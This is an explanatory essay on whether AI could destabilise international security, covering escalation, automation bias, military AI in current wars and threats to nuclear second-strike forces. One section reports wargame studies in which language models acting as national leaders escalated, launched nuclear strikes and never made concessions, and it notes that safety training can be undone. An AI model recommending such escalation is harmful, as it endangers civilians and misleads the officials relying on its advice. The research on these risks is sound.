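# Could AI destabilise international security, and what has the United Nations done about it since 2023?

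## What would it mean for AI to destabilise international security?

International security is the study and practice of keeping states from war and limiting the damage when war happens. Artificial intelligence (AI) first entered the subject through autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Diplomats have argued about these weapons for more than a decade. Since 2023 the subject has widened to include other military uses of AI, and civilian AI as well. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes armed forces that use AI, or are trying it out, to plan missions, sort surveillance footage, guard computer networks and route supply convoys. Civilian AI matters because a system that writes software for a bank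 can also help an intruder break into one, and an economic or political crisis can bring down a state without an invasion.

Researchers disagree about whether AI makes war, crisis or state breakdown more likely. They also use "destabilise" in different senses, most of which originated in the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union.

### The vocabulary of stability

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing potential attackers that they would lose more than they would gain. Early in the war in Ukraine, for example, Vladimir Putin put Russian nuclear forces on special alert, which many observers read as an attempt to keep NATO out. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines provide this capability because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy.

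Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* defines strategic stability as a condition in which neither of two nuclear-armed adversaries has an incentive to strike first in a crisis or to expand its nuclear arsenal. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to write this condition into their 1972 treaties, which limited missiles and missile defences.

The first part is crisis stability. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who worked out the theory in 1960, saw that the fear of being struck first can push a state to strike first, even if neither side wanted war when the crisis began. American bombers created this kind of instability in the 1950s. War plans sent them to crowded overseas bases, where, by one calculation, 120 Soviet bombs could have destroyed at least three-quarters of them, so both sides had reason to strike early.

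The second part, arms-race stability, is the absence of a similar pressure to build weapons. It was missing in 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev authorised a major build-up of long-range missiles after learning that the Americans had studied a first strike.

Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, treats the two parts as one phenomenon at different speeds. A state that fears for its nuclear forces can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. He defines deterrence between two states as stable when fear of a nuclear first strike in a crisis gives neither a reason to change how it arms, deploys or uses its forces. He counts perceived reasons as well as real ones, which matters for AI because a submarine-hunting algorithm that doesn't work could still provoke a build-up if the other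 side's admirals think it might work.

A security dilemma works the same way. One state takes a step for its own safety, a second state sees it as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Missile defences are the textbook example, since defences that protect cities could also intercept the few missiles a rival has left after a first strike against it.

Escalation is a rise in the scale or violence of a conflict, whether intended or not. The United States escalated on purpose when it bombed North Vietnam in measured steps to change Hanoi's behaviour. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, distinguishes such coercion from inadvertent escalation, in which a limited conflict gets out of control and becomes a larger one.

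He also points out that states do not always want stability, which makes the whole vocabulary awkward. In 1961, while Schelling was helping to found the theory of arms control, he advised President Kennedy that any nuclear use over Berlin should aim mainly to raise the risk to Moscow, and that the target's military value was secondary. A government could likewise adopt AI knowing that it frightens the other side.

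Governments also disagree on the definition. Acton lists three senses in use, taken from the American arms negotiator Edward Warner. The narrowest is the two-part definition above. A broader sense covers any absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest covers peaceful and harmonious relations in general. Washington and Moscow first agreed on a use of the term in a joint statement of June 1990, and PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) shows how closely that use was tied to the technical question of who gains from striking first. Acton reported in 2013 that much of the Chinese literature held that the concept presupposes a rough balance of power and so could not be applied directly to China and the United States, whose rivalry in AI now causes the most concern.

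### Frontier models, agents and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft a contract, translate an intercepted message or look for a flaw in a program. An AI agent is a system, usually built on such a model, that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. For example, an agent can log in to a computer network and change its settings, whereas a chatbot answers questions about the network. Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run these systems. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres, so it is the part of AI that governments can most easily count.

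AI capabilities have grown quickly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) gives an estimate of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours, which is about the limit of what its current tasks can measure reliably. A correction to the method in March 2026 lowered recent estimates by up to 20 per cent, far too little to change the trend. By comparison, the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva has a three-year mandate.

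The meaning of "AI" shifts. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observes that people tend to reserve the term for whatever computers cannot yet do. He analyses only algorithms designed for a specific task, such as recognising a missile launch, and excludes general systems that could tackle new problems by themselves. Many of the more alarming arguments concern those general systems, and evidence about either kind of system is of little use in judging the other.

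### Five routes to instability

The arguments that AI destabilises international security follow five routes.

1. Faster or mistaken escalation. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe the "flash war", in which two adversaries' systems react to each other in microseconds and a clash grows before any commander can stop it. A slower version needs only a decision aid that recommends harsh action and an officer who trusts it too much.

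2. Weaker nuclear deterrence. If AI could combine data from drones and undersea sensors well enough to track mobile missiles and submarines, their owner might lose confidence in its second strike and feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them.

3. A race that tempts states to strike early. Competition can push armed forces to field systems they have barely tested. It can also persuade a state that its rival will soon be too strong to resist, and a rising rival cannot credibly promise to behave well later (political scientists call this a commitment problem).

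4. Attacks or accidents by AI systems. Armed groups can repurpose commercial or open-source AI, and an agent may do damage in a foreign network that nobody ordered. In both cases the victim's government has to decide whom to blame, probably in a hurry.

5. Economic or informational damage to states. Sudden losses of jobs or revenue could weaken a government from within, and machine-made falsehoods could erode the trust on which it depends. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, accordingly count a state's resources and its ability to understand a changing environment alongside deterrence and military force.

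The narrow, nuclear sense of stability fits the second route exactly, the first and third in part, and the fifth hardly at all. Someone who says that AI-made disinformation "destabilises" a country means something closer to Warner's broadest sense, so a nuclear strategist who denies that AI is destabilising may not be contradicting them.

Each route to instability also has a stabilising counterpart. Faster detection of a missile launch could give leaders more minutes to think. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, add that good data analysis in a crisis might help decision-makers distinguish real signals from noise, although they report that the contributors to their collection are pessimistic in the short to medium term. The strongest reason for reassurance seems to be Horowitz's point that militaries want their systems to work and dislike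 handing over control of their most destructive weapons. Much of the alarm depends on the assumption that they will disregard both concerns.

### Cause or accelerant?

AI could cause a war or crisis that would not have happened without it. It could also be an accelerant, making fighting between states already at odds faster, larger or harder to stop. These two claims require different evidence and often different remedies. A government that wants to slow down a war will look for limits on particular AI systems, while one that fears AI could cause a war has to worry about what its rivals believe long before any fighting starts.

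Sceptics have long doubted technological explanations for war. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, argues that any explanation must include geopolitics, and that new technology in the hands of the United States and its allies will probably reinforce stability. But a security dilemma arises when the other side does not see those states as defensive. Acton gives a better answer to the sceptics. He grants that political quarrels drive wars, and says no serious advocate of stability ever claimed that vulnerable missiles start one on their own. The claim is that when relations have already broken down, fear of a first strike can turn a crisis into a war. On that reading, AI is one of the conditions that make a quarrel deadlier, and it counts as a cause of war if the quarrel would otherwise not have led to one.

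To show that AI was a cause, researchers would want records (minutes, system logs, later testimony) that leaders attacked, alerted their forces or began to build weapons because of something an AI system did, or because of what they believed a rival's AI could do. They would also want a reason to think that the leaders would otherwise have held back, such as a similar dispute without AI that did not escalate. This would be hard to prove. CNAS (2024), a Washington think-tank, notes that political scientists have spent decades arguing over whether mobilisation plans drew Europe into war in 1914. They have far better archives for that question than anyone will have for an algorithm's role in a crisis.

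Near misses would be the most useful early evidence. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and reported it as one. Machine learning had no part in that incident. If an AI system produced a comparable false alarm and an officer reported it as real, there would be much more than reasoning to support the claim that AI could destabilise international security. Persi Paoli and colleagues propose a mechanism for states to report such incidents to one another.

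The accelerant claim is easier to test, because armies are already using AI in wars. The evidence would be a shorter interval between spotting a target and striking it, many more strikes in a day, or a move to heavier weapons sooner than in comparable earlier wars. Escalation is still hard to measure, however. Lin-Greenberg (2023), in *Evaluating Escalation*, argues that researchers tend to compare a single new technology with "traditional" forces and neglect how the various means of force rank against each other. A count of incidents cannot show, for example, whether shooting down a drone is as serious as shooting down a piloted aircraft.

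The evidence is thin for now, and Horowitz says researchers lack what they need to assess the question empirically, especially in the nuclear domain. Trinkunas and Lin note that cyber weapons, drones and hypersonic missiles have not so far led to nuclear escalation in Ukraine, but warn that it is too early to draw conclusions from this. The lack of nuclear escalation in one war could reflect strong deterrence or luck.

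### Where states can decide something

States have to work through a forum to respond collectively, and the forums differ in membership and in how many states it takes to block a proposal. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the 1980 treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023 outside the UN.

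| Forum | Members | How it decides | Do its decisions bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 15 states: five permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States) and ten elected for two years | Nine votes in favour; any permanent member can veto a substantive decision | It can bind all UN members, though debates and statements do not |
| General Assembly | All 193 UN members | One vote each; a majority, or two-thirds on important questions | No, but it can create UN bodies and commission reports |
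| CCW | States that have joined the convention | Consensus | A new protocol would bind only the states that accept it |
| Summits such as REAIM | Governments that attend, often with companies and researchers | Each government chooses whether to endorse the closing text | No |

Under a consensus rule, a text passes only if no participant objects. This gives every member a veto, which only five have in the Security Council, and favours members content with the status quo, since they can preserve it by objecting. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, show the effect on the wording. The CCW's expert group has a mandate to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result would be legally binding. Its members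 have argued at length over whether to keep the word "lethal", because a narrower definition would cover fewer weapons.

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with Israel, Russia and the United States among the six. Any one of those three could have blocked the same text in Geneva, where decisions require consensus. But the Assembly's resolution only expresses the majority's opinion and does not bind them.

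States that lose patience with consensus can negotiate outside the UN. Bruun and colleagues cite the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which willing governments negotiated this way. Both treaties bind their parties, but China, Russia and the United States joined neither. An AI treaty without them would leave out much of the world's military power and most of its frontier models. Consensus has an advantage here, because any agreement it produces has the assent of the states that would have to change their behaviour.

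The Security Council is the only body in the table that could impose a rule on states that had not agreed to it. But any of its five permanent members, which include the two leading AI powers, can veto a rule it does not want to be bound by.

The forums are also divided by subject. Bruun and colleagues find that the UN clearly separates military AI from civilian AI. The new UN bodies for civilian AI exclude military uses from their mandates. The technology is harder to separate, because an army and a hospital can buy the same frontier model. Persi Paoli and colleagues, who wrote when no UN process covered military AI as a whole, warned that narrowly specialised bodies could leave gaps for malicious actors to exploit.

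## Could military AI make a crisis escalate faster or by mistake?

Military AI could make a crisis escalate faster because it helps armed forces hit a target before it moves or fires. Suppose two navies face each other across a disputed strait. One buys software that picks out ships in satellite and drone images, checks them against intelligence files and sends its commander a list of targets, all in a few minutes instead of several hours. In a crisis, the other navy would now have less time to move its ships or ask its capital for instructions, so it buys similar software and lets its local commanders fire sooner. Both governments now expect to lose ships if they wait, even though neither has become more aggressive.

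Short deadlines limit how well officers can check the software's advice. An officer with an hour can call the radar station, look at a second source and ask why the rival would attack today, but one with forty seconds can do little more than accept or reject what the screen shows. Very fast missiles or computer intrusions may require an even quicker response, which gives commanders a reason to let the software respond by itself.

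If both sides do this, their systems will interact for the first time during the crisis. Engineers don't have the other side's software, so they can test their own only against a guess at how it behaves. A patrol drone might turn towards a ship to identify it, the ship's defences might classify the turn as an attack and shoot, and the drone's escorts might return fire, all within limits that the engineers on each side thought cautious. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that many AI systems are opaque, adapt as they run and depend heavily on context, which makes it hard to judge how far to trust them. Exercises are a limited guide, because conditions in a crisis are almost by definition different.

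In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, compares a "flash war" to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, one investment firm's program began selling a very large number of stock-index futures without regard to price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, and the falling price set off more selling. At its low, the Dow Jones index was about 9 per cent below the previous day's close. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Scharre worries that war has no such safeguard, because nobody can halt two navies at once and undo their actions afterwards, as an exchange can halt all traders and cancel absurd trades.

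The analogy is loose because the trading programs could trade without a person's approval, whereas armed forces generally still want a person to approve an attack. Ships and aircraft also take time to move, and they run out of ammunition. A true flash war is therefore easiest to imagine in cyber operations and missile defence. Slower escalation, driven by officers' trust in their decision aids, seems more likely.

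Few studies have directly tested how military AI affects escalation. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation ran a wargame in which human players commanded imaginary autonomous forces in Asia. The speed of those forces led to escalation that the players had not intended. Because this was a single game with hypothetical weapons, it shows little more than that such escalation is conceivable.

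### How far people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because no alarm sounded. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Mistakes by either a weapon system or its operators can be fatal. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Neither system used machine learning, but the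 two cases show that keeping a human in the loop is an incomplete safeguard, because the human can also make the mistake.

The largest experiment on the question is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, sometimes wrong, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. People with almost no experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced.

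Soldiers might behave differently, so Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent and the civilians in 9 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and the civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time.

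This result is moderately reassuring about blind obedience to machines, but it probably understates the danger. Participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the recommendation, while an operator working from a computer-generated target list sees the machine's answer first. The experiment also could not measure failures to act when the system gives no recommendation, and the cadets were earning course credit in a survey that took about 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with an inconsistent one, so officers may check software less as it improves.

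### Language models in simulated crises

A language model can recommend actions such as a blockade, whereas a target-recognition program can only misidentify an object such as an aircraft. The Pentagon was testing five language models for military planning in 2023, and researchers have since asked what such models would advise or do in a crisis.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight fictional nations, all controlled by the same model in any given run. Over 14 turns, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and a raw version of GPT-4) ten times in each of three scenarios. They scored actions from minus 2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

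Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the two weeks. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up roughly 0.2 per cent of its actions there, or about one per run. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any scenario. The raw GPT-4 had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, and about 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete. The gap between the raw and the finished GPT-4 still suggests that much of a model's restraint comes from a late stage of training that users can sometimes undo.

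The study had no human players, but Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared people with language models in *Human vs. Machine*. In their experiment, 214 national-security experts played teams of American decision-makers in a fictional crisis with China, and the models faced the same choices. Humans and models broadly agreed at a general level but differed in particular actions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the study's wording that model responses "can be more aggressive" and notes that they shift considerably with the scenario. Later writers have tended to state the result more strongly. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises it as models being significantly more aggressive than the experts.

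Payne's own study has drawn the most attention. He set three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time.

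At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Nuclear moves seldom worked as deterrents, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of them. The models could also choose from eight kinds of concession, but none ever did.

For a decision aid, the effect of deadlines is more troubling than these totals. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, and its median peak was 175 on a scale that ends at 1,000. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and its median peak was 900. An evaluator who had tested it only in open-ended games would have called it cautious, although real crises often come with deadlines.

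Payne also added random accidents to the games. With a probability of 5 to 15 per cent, an accident pushed a nuclear-level move one to three rungs higher than the player had chosen, and the opponent was not told. Of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament, only Gemini's was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step and an accident raised it to all-out war, according to Payne's main text, though some of his footnotes still describe all-out war as its choice. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum critique, concentrates on how he designed and interpreted this feature. The feature deserves scrutiny, since Payne set the accident rate himself and the games cannot show how often real forces misfire. They do illustrate why accidents are worse high on the ladder, where a slip of one or two rungs can mean all-out nuclear war.

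The game's rules may explain much of the aggression. On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung of the escalation ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but a side could still win with its army ruined. A player who made concessions would lose territory, so the absence of concessions is weaker evidence about the models than it first appears.

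Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, tested a version of this objection. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states in which AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed two features of Payne's design at once, so they do not claim to know which one mattered. To find out, they propose a few hundred runs with a single model, a cheap test that nobody had done before the results made headlines.

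In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest a rival explanation, that the models learned from a lopsided set of texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept a defeat or end a war. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it. They voice their doubts in private, so those doubts don't appear in training data. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could have learned the logic of coercion from its training data and apply it only when a game gives it something to win. If the content of the training data matters, its language might too. Payne ran every game in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* asks whether the cultural associations of another language could strengthen restraint.

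Panda and Reddie also object to calling these experiments wargames, because analysts use wargames to study how people reason under pressure and these games have no people in them. League and Dawson reply that machine behaviour is worth studying if machines are going to advise people. They seem to be right, but this narrows the conclusions the results can support. A simulation can show that a model's advice reverses when someone adds a deadline, or that one model is more aggressive than another under the same prompt. Repeating the simulation cannot show whether the model behaves as a human would, and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons with human decisions in realistic exercises remain scarce. It also cannot show whether the model would behave the same way in an unfamiliar crisis. In some of League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, the model playing France invaded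 Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the board, apparently because France had done so in the real war.

Above all, a game between models leaves out the president, who might ignore a model's advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told the news site Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though he added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. The chance of a mistaken escalation then depends on how often the model recommends something rash and how often officers go along with it. Rivera and Payne studied the first question. Kahn and colleagues studied the second, but they used aircraft silhouettes rather than crises. No large experiment has yet tested both together.

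### Evidence from current wars

Armies have demonstrably adopted software that helps people choose targets. The best-documented case is the American Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other intelligence. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, the US 18th Airborne Corps used it to do with 20 people what had taken a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. According to a Bloomberg report, in the 2026 war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran, US Central Command used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and struck thousands of targets in a short time. Outsiders cannot check how much of the speed was due to the software.

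Ukraine's defence ministry says it has deployed Delta at all levels of its forces. The system merges sensor data into a shared picture of the battlefield. Kahn and colleagues list it with two other Ukrainian systems, GisArta and Kropyva, that also provide recommendations. Claims about autonomous drones in that war need more caution, because although some drones carry software that keeps them on a target after jamming cuts the radio link, a pilot has usually picked the target by then. The Institute for the Study of War called its 2025 assessment of Russian and Ukrainian drones *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

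In Gaza, Israel has used two systems called Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations and to search databases of suspected militants. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that officers spent as little as 20 seconds on a target that Lavender had marked, and the Israeli army denied that the system picked targets for it. Kahn and colleagues consider the 20-second claim probably wrong, based on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, and attribute the pattern of strikes to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. That explanation would shift some of the blame from the software to commanders, but the outcome would be no better, because a commander who lowers the required level of confidence can approve many doubtful strikes with one decision.

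The evidence for Sudan is weaker. Both the army and the Rapid Support Forces attack with drones, but a remote pilot can carry out such attacks without AI, and a video of an explosion does not show who or what selected the target. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, noted in November 2026 that public information often does not show how far humans were involved in individual attacks. This is especially true of Sudan.

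There is decent evidence that AI has shortened the time to strike, and some evidence that it has increased the number of strikes. It is less clear whether AI made any of these wars escalate. The United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets because its leaders had decided on a large campaign, and they might have ordered the same campaign at a slower pace without Maven. None of these accounts describes automated systems on opposing sides reacting to each other, so the flash war is still a hypothesis.

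### Why AI might restrain escalation

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, argues against the picture of runaway machines. It treats current AI as a tool for prediction, which means filling in missing information, such as that a shape is probably a tank or that a pump will probably fail next month. Decisions also require data to predict from and judgment about what the outcomes are worth, and both become more valuable as prediction gets easier. For example, a commander with a thousand reliable target identifications has more need of someone who can say which targets would widen the war if attacked.

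AI should therefore do well at tasks such as maintenance and supply, where data are plentiful and the aim is clear, but badly at deciding whether to escalate, where data are scarce and people disagree about the aim. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to exploit AI's dependence on good data and clear aims by corrupting the data and confusing the people involved. They expect AI-assisted wars to be full of uncertainty and organisational friction, and probably slower than either enthusiasts or alarmists imagine.

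This argument is persuasive about what a competent army would do. It is less reassuring about what armies will do in a hurry, because a military can badly need human judgment and still not leave time for it. Judgment can also be exercised earlier. If a commander in Gaza decided in advance how much confidence was enough, a human did exercise judgment, but without seeing the individual case. Kahn and colleagues similarly warn that standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. A unit following such procedures could rely too heavily on the algorithm even if none of its officers had automation bias.

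Better intelligence could also encourage restraint. Governments often prepare for the worst because they cannot tell an exercise from a mobilisation. Software that analyses thousands of satellite images a day could help them see when tanks are returning to base, and a government that trusts its information about the other side can wait before acting. But the same information shows where the tanks are, which could tempt a government to attack them. Whether it feels reassured or tempted depends on what it wants and how vulnerable the targets are. This problem is especially serious when the targets are nuclear missiles.

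Uncrewed weapons may also make an incident less likely to escalate, since leaders face less pressure to retaliate for the loss of a machine. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in reply and then called them off, saying that the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's experiments with military officers, reported in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), players responded with less force to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. But governments also send drones on missions they would think too risky for a pilot, so there may be more incidents even if each is less dangerous. The restraint in 2019 also depended on having time to reconsider. Trump said that he stopped the strike ten minutes before it was due, which was possible only because a person still controlled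 the response.

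## Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, which means that enough of a state's weapons must survive an attack for it to retaliate. AI could weaken deterrence by helping a rival find the weapons that a state expects to survive, or by contributing to a false alarm that leads a government to retaliate for an attack that never happened.

A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. States guard against one by hardening their missiles, usually in reinforced silos, by hiding them, and by having more than an enemy could hit. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was eroding the first two protections while arms control had reduced the third. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American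 submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would have about a 90 per cent chance today. Most of that gain came from better guidance, which has little to do with AI, but it means that deterrence now depends heavily on hiding weapons. Russia and China carry many of their missiles on trucks, and Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines.

### Finding the hidden weapons

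A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile between hiding places such as tunnels and bridges. Satellites, drones and radio intercepts collect more data about these trucks than human analysts can examine. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a think-tank, analysed the problem in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained their reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. They think AI is well suited to finding the launchers, partly because China parades its own through Beijing, which provides photographs for training the software. Even an approximate location is useful, because an attacker can bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. Software that halves this area roughly halves the number of warheads required.

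Even after an attacker finds a launcher, the launcher can drive away while the attacker's missile is in the air. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND study based on three workshops with AI and nuclear experts, reports a model of this problem. To be confident of destroying one launcher, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads from a submarine ten minutes away, or five 100-kiloton warheads. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could be enough. From very close range, even conventional weapons might work, which would make the threat more believable because a president would find it much easier to order a conventional attack than a nuclear one.

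Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, and the sea is so noisy and modern submarines so quiet that two of them occasionally collide. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite images of wakes. But Horowitz doubts that underwater drones could track submarines in real time, because they have little room for batteries and can barely communicate. Lieber and Press point out that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy agrees that the Americans were good at this but says they were never close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Both claims can be true, because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

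A disarming strike against a large arsenal is likely to succeed only if the attacker is almost certain to destroy each launcher. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average 10 survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003 per cent. If the attacker's chance against each launcher rises to 99 per cent, one survives on average and the chance that none survives rises to about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each launcher.

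In reality, the launchers' fates are correlated. They are often the same model of truck, and their crews follow the same drills, so software that recognises one will probably recognise the rest, and a trick that hides one may hide them all. Suppose that on nine days in ten the software works and the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.99, but on the tenth day the defender has fooled it and the probability is 0.09. On average, 10 launchers still survive. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.00003 to about 0.33, which will worry the defender. There is also a one-in-ten chance that about 91 survive, which will worry a rational attacker. Firing more warheads doesn't solve the attacker's problem, because a second warhead can destroy a silo that the first one missed but is no use against a truck that nobody has found.

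Strategists disagree about how much it matters if a few nuclear weapons survive an attack. According to Winter-Levy, most academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Missile defence makes this dispute more important, because fewer missiles are easier to intercept. Lalwani expects American defences to work against a single long-range missile but to do much worse against a barrage. AI could help interceptors distinguish warheads from decoys, but the defender would have to train it on data that enemies have strong reasons to falsify.

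### Countermeasures and the arms race

States can do a lot to hide their weapons. They can hang netting over roads, build fake launchers, jam sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. In a crisis they could shoot down the satellites used to find their missile trucks. Many of these measures are cheap, and a country doesn't need to match its rival's AI to use them.

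Decoys are effective because the attacker has a limited number of warheads. An attacker that aims three warheads at each launcher needs 300 to attack 100 launchers. If the owner adds 400 decoys that the attacker can't distinguish from real launchers, the attacker needs 1,500. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic arsenals until it expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads.

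AI may also help the side that is hiding. At one of the RAND workshops, a group of mostly nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on programs that learn to generate convincing fakes, disagreed because most machine-learning systems are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them. Geist has since moved further in this direction, and Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that helps deterrence survive.

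The simplest countermeasure is to build more missiles. If a country has 200 launchers instead of 100, an attacker with an independent 0.99 probability of destroying each one has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. China is already expanding its forces. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, reports that new missile fields and silos have given China 350 more launchers, in addition to about 140 others on land. Nobody has shown that fear of AI prompted this expansion, and China had other reasons to worry about American weapons. Whatever China's reasons, American planners may want more warheads to aim at the new launchers.

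Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. They acknowledge that this could fuel an arms race but consider one almost inevitable, because the sensors and precision weapons that armies want for conventional wars also threaten nuclear forces. They are probably right that the United States won't give up good sensors, but that is a weak argument for adding nuclear weapons designed to exploit them, since a rival can distinguish a better satellite from a larger first-strike force.

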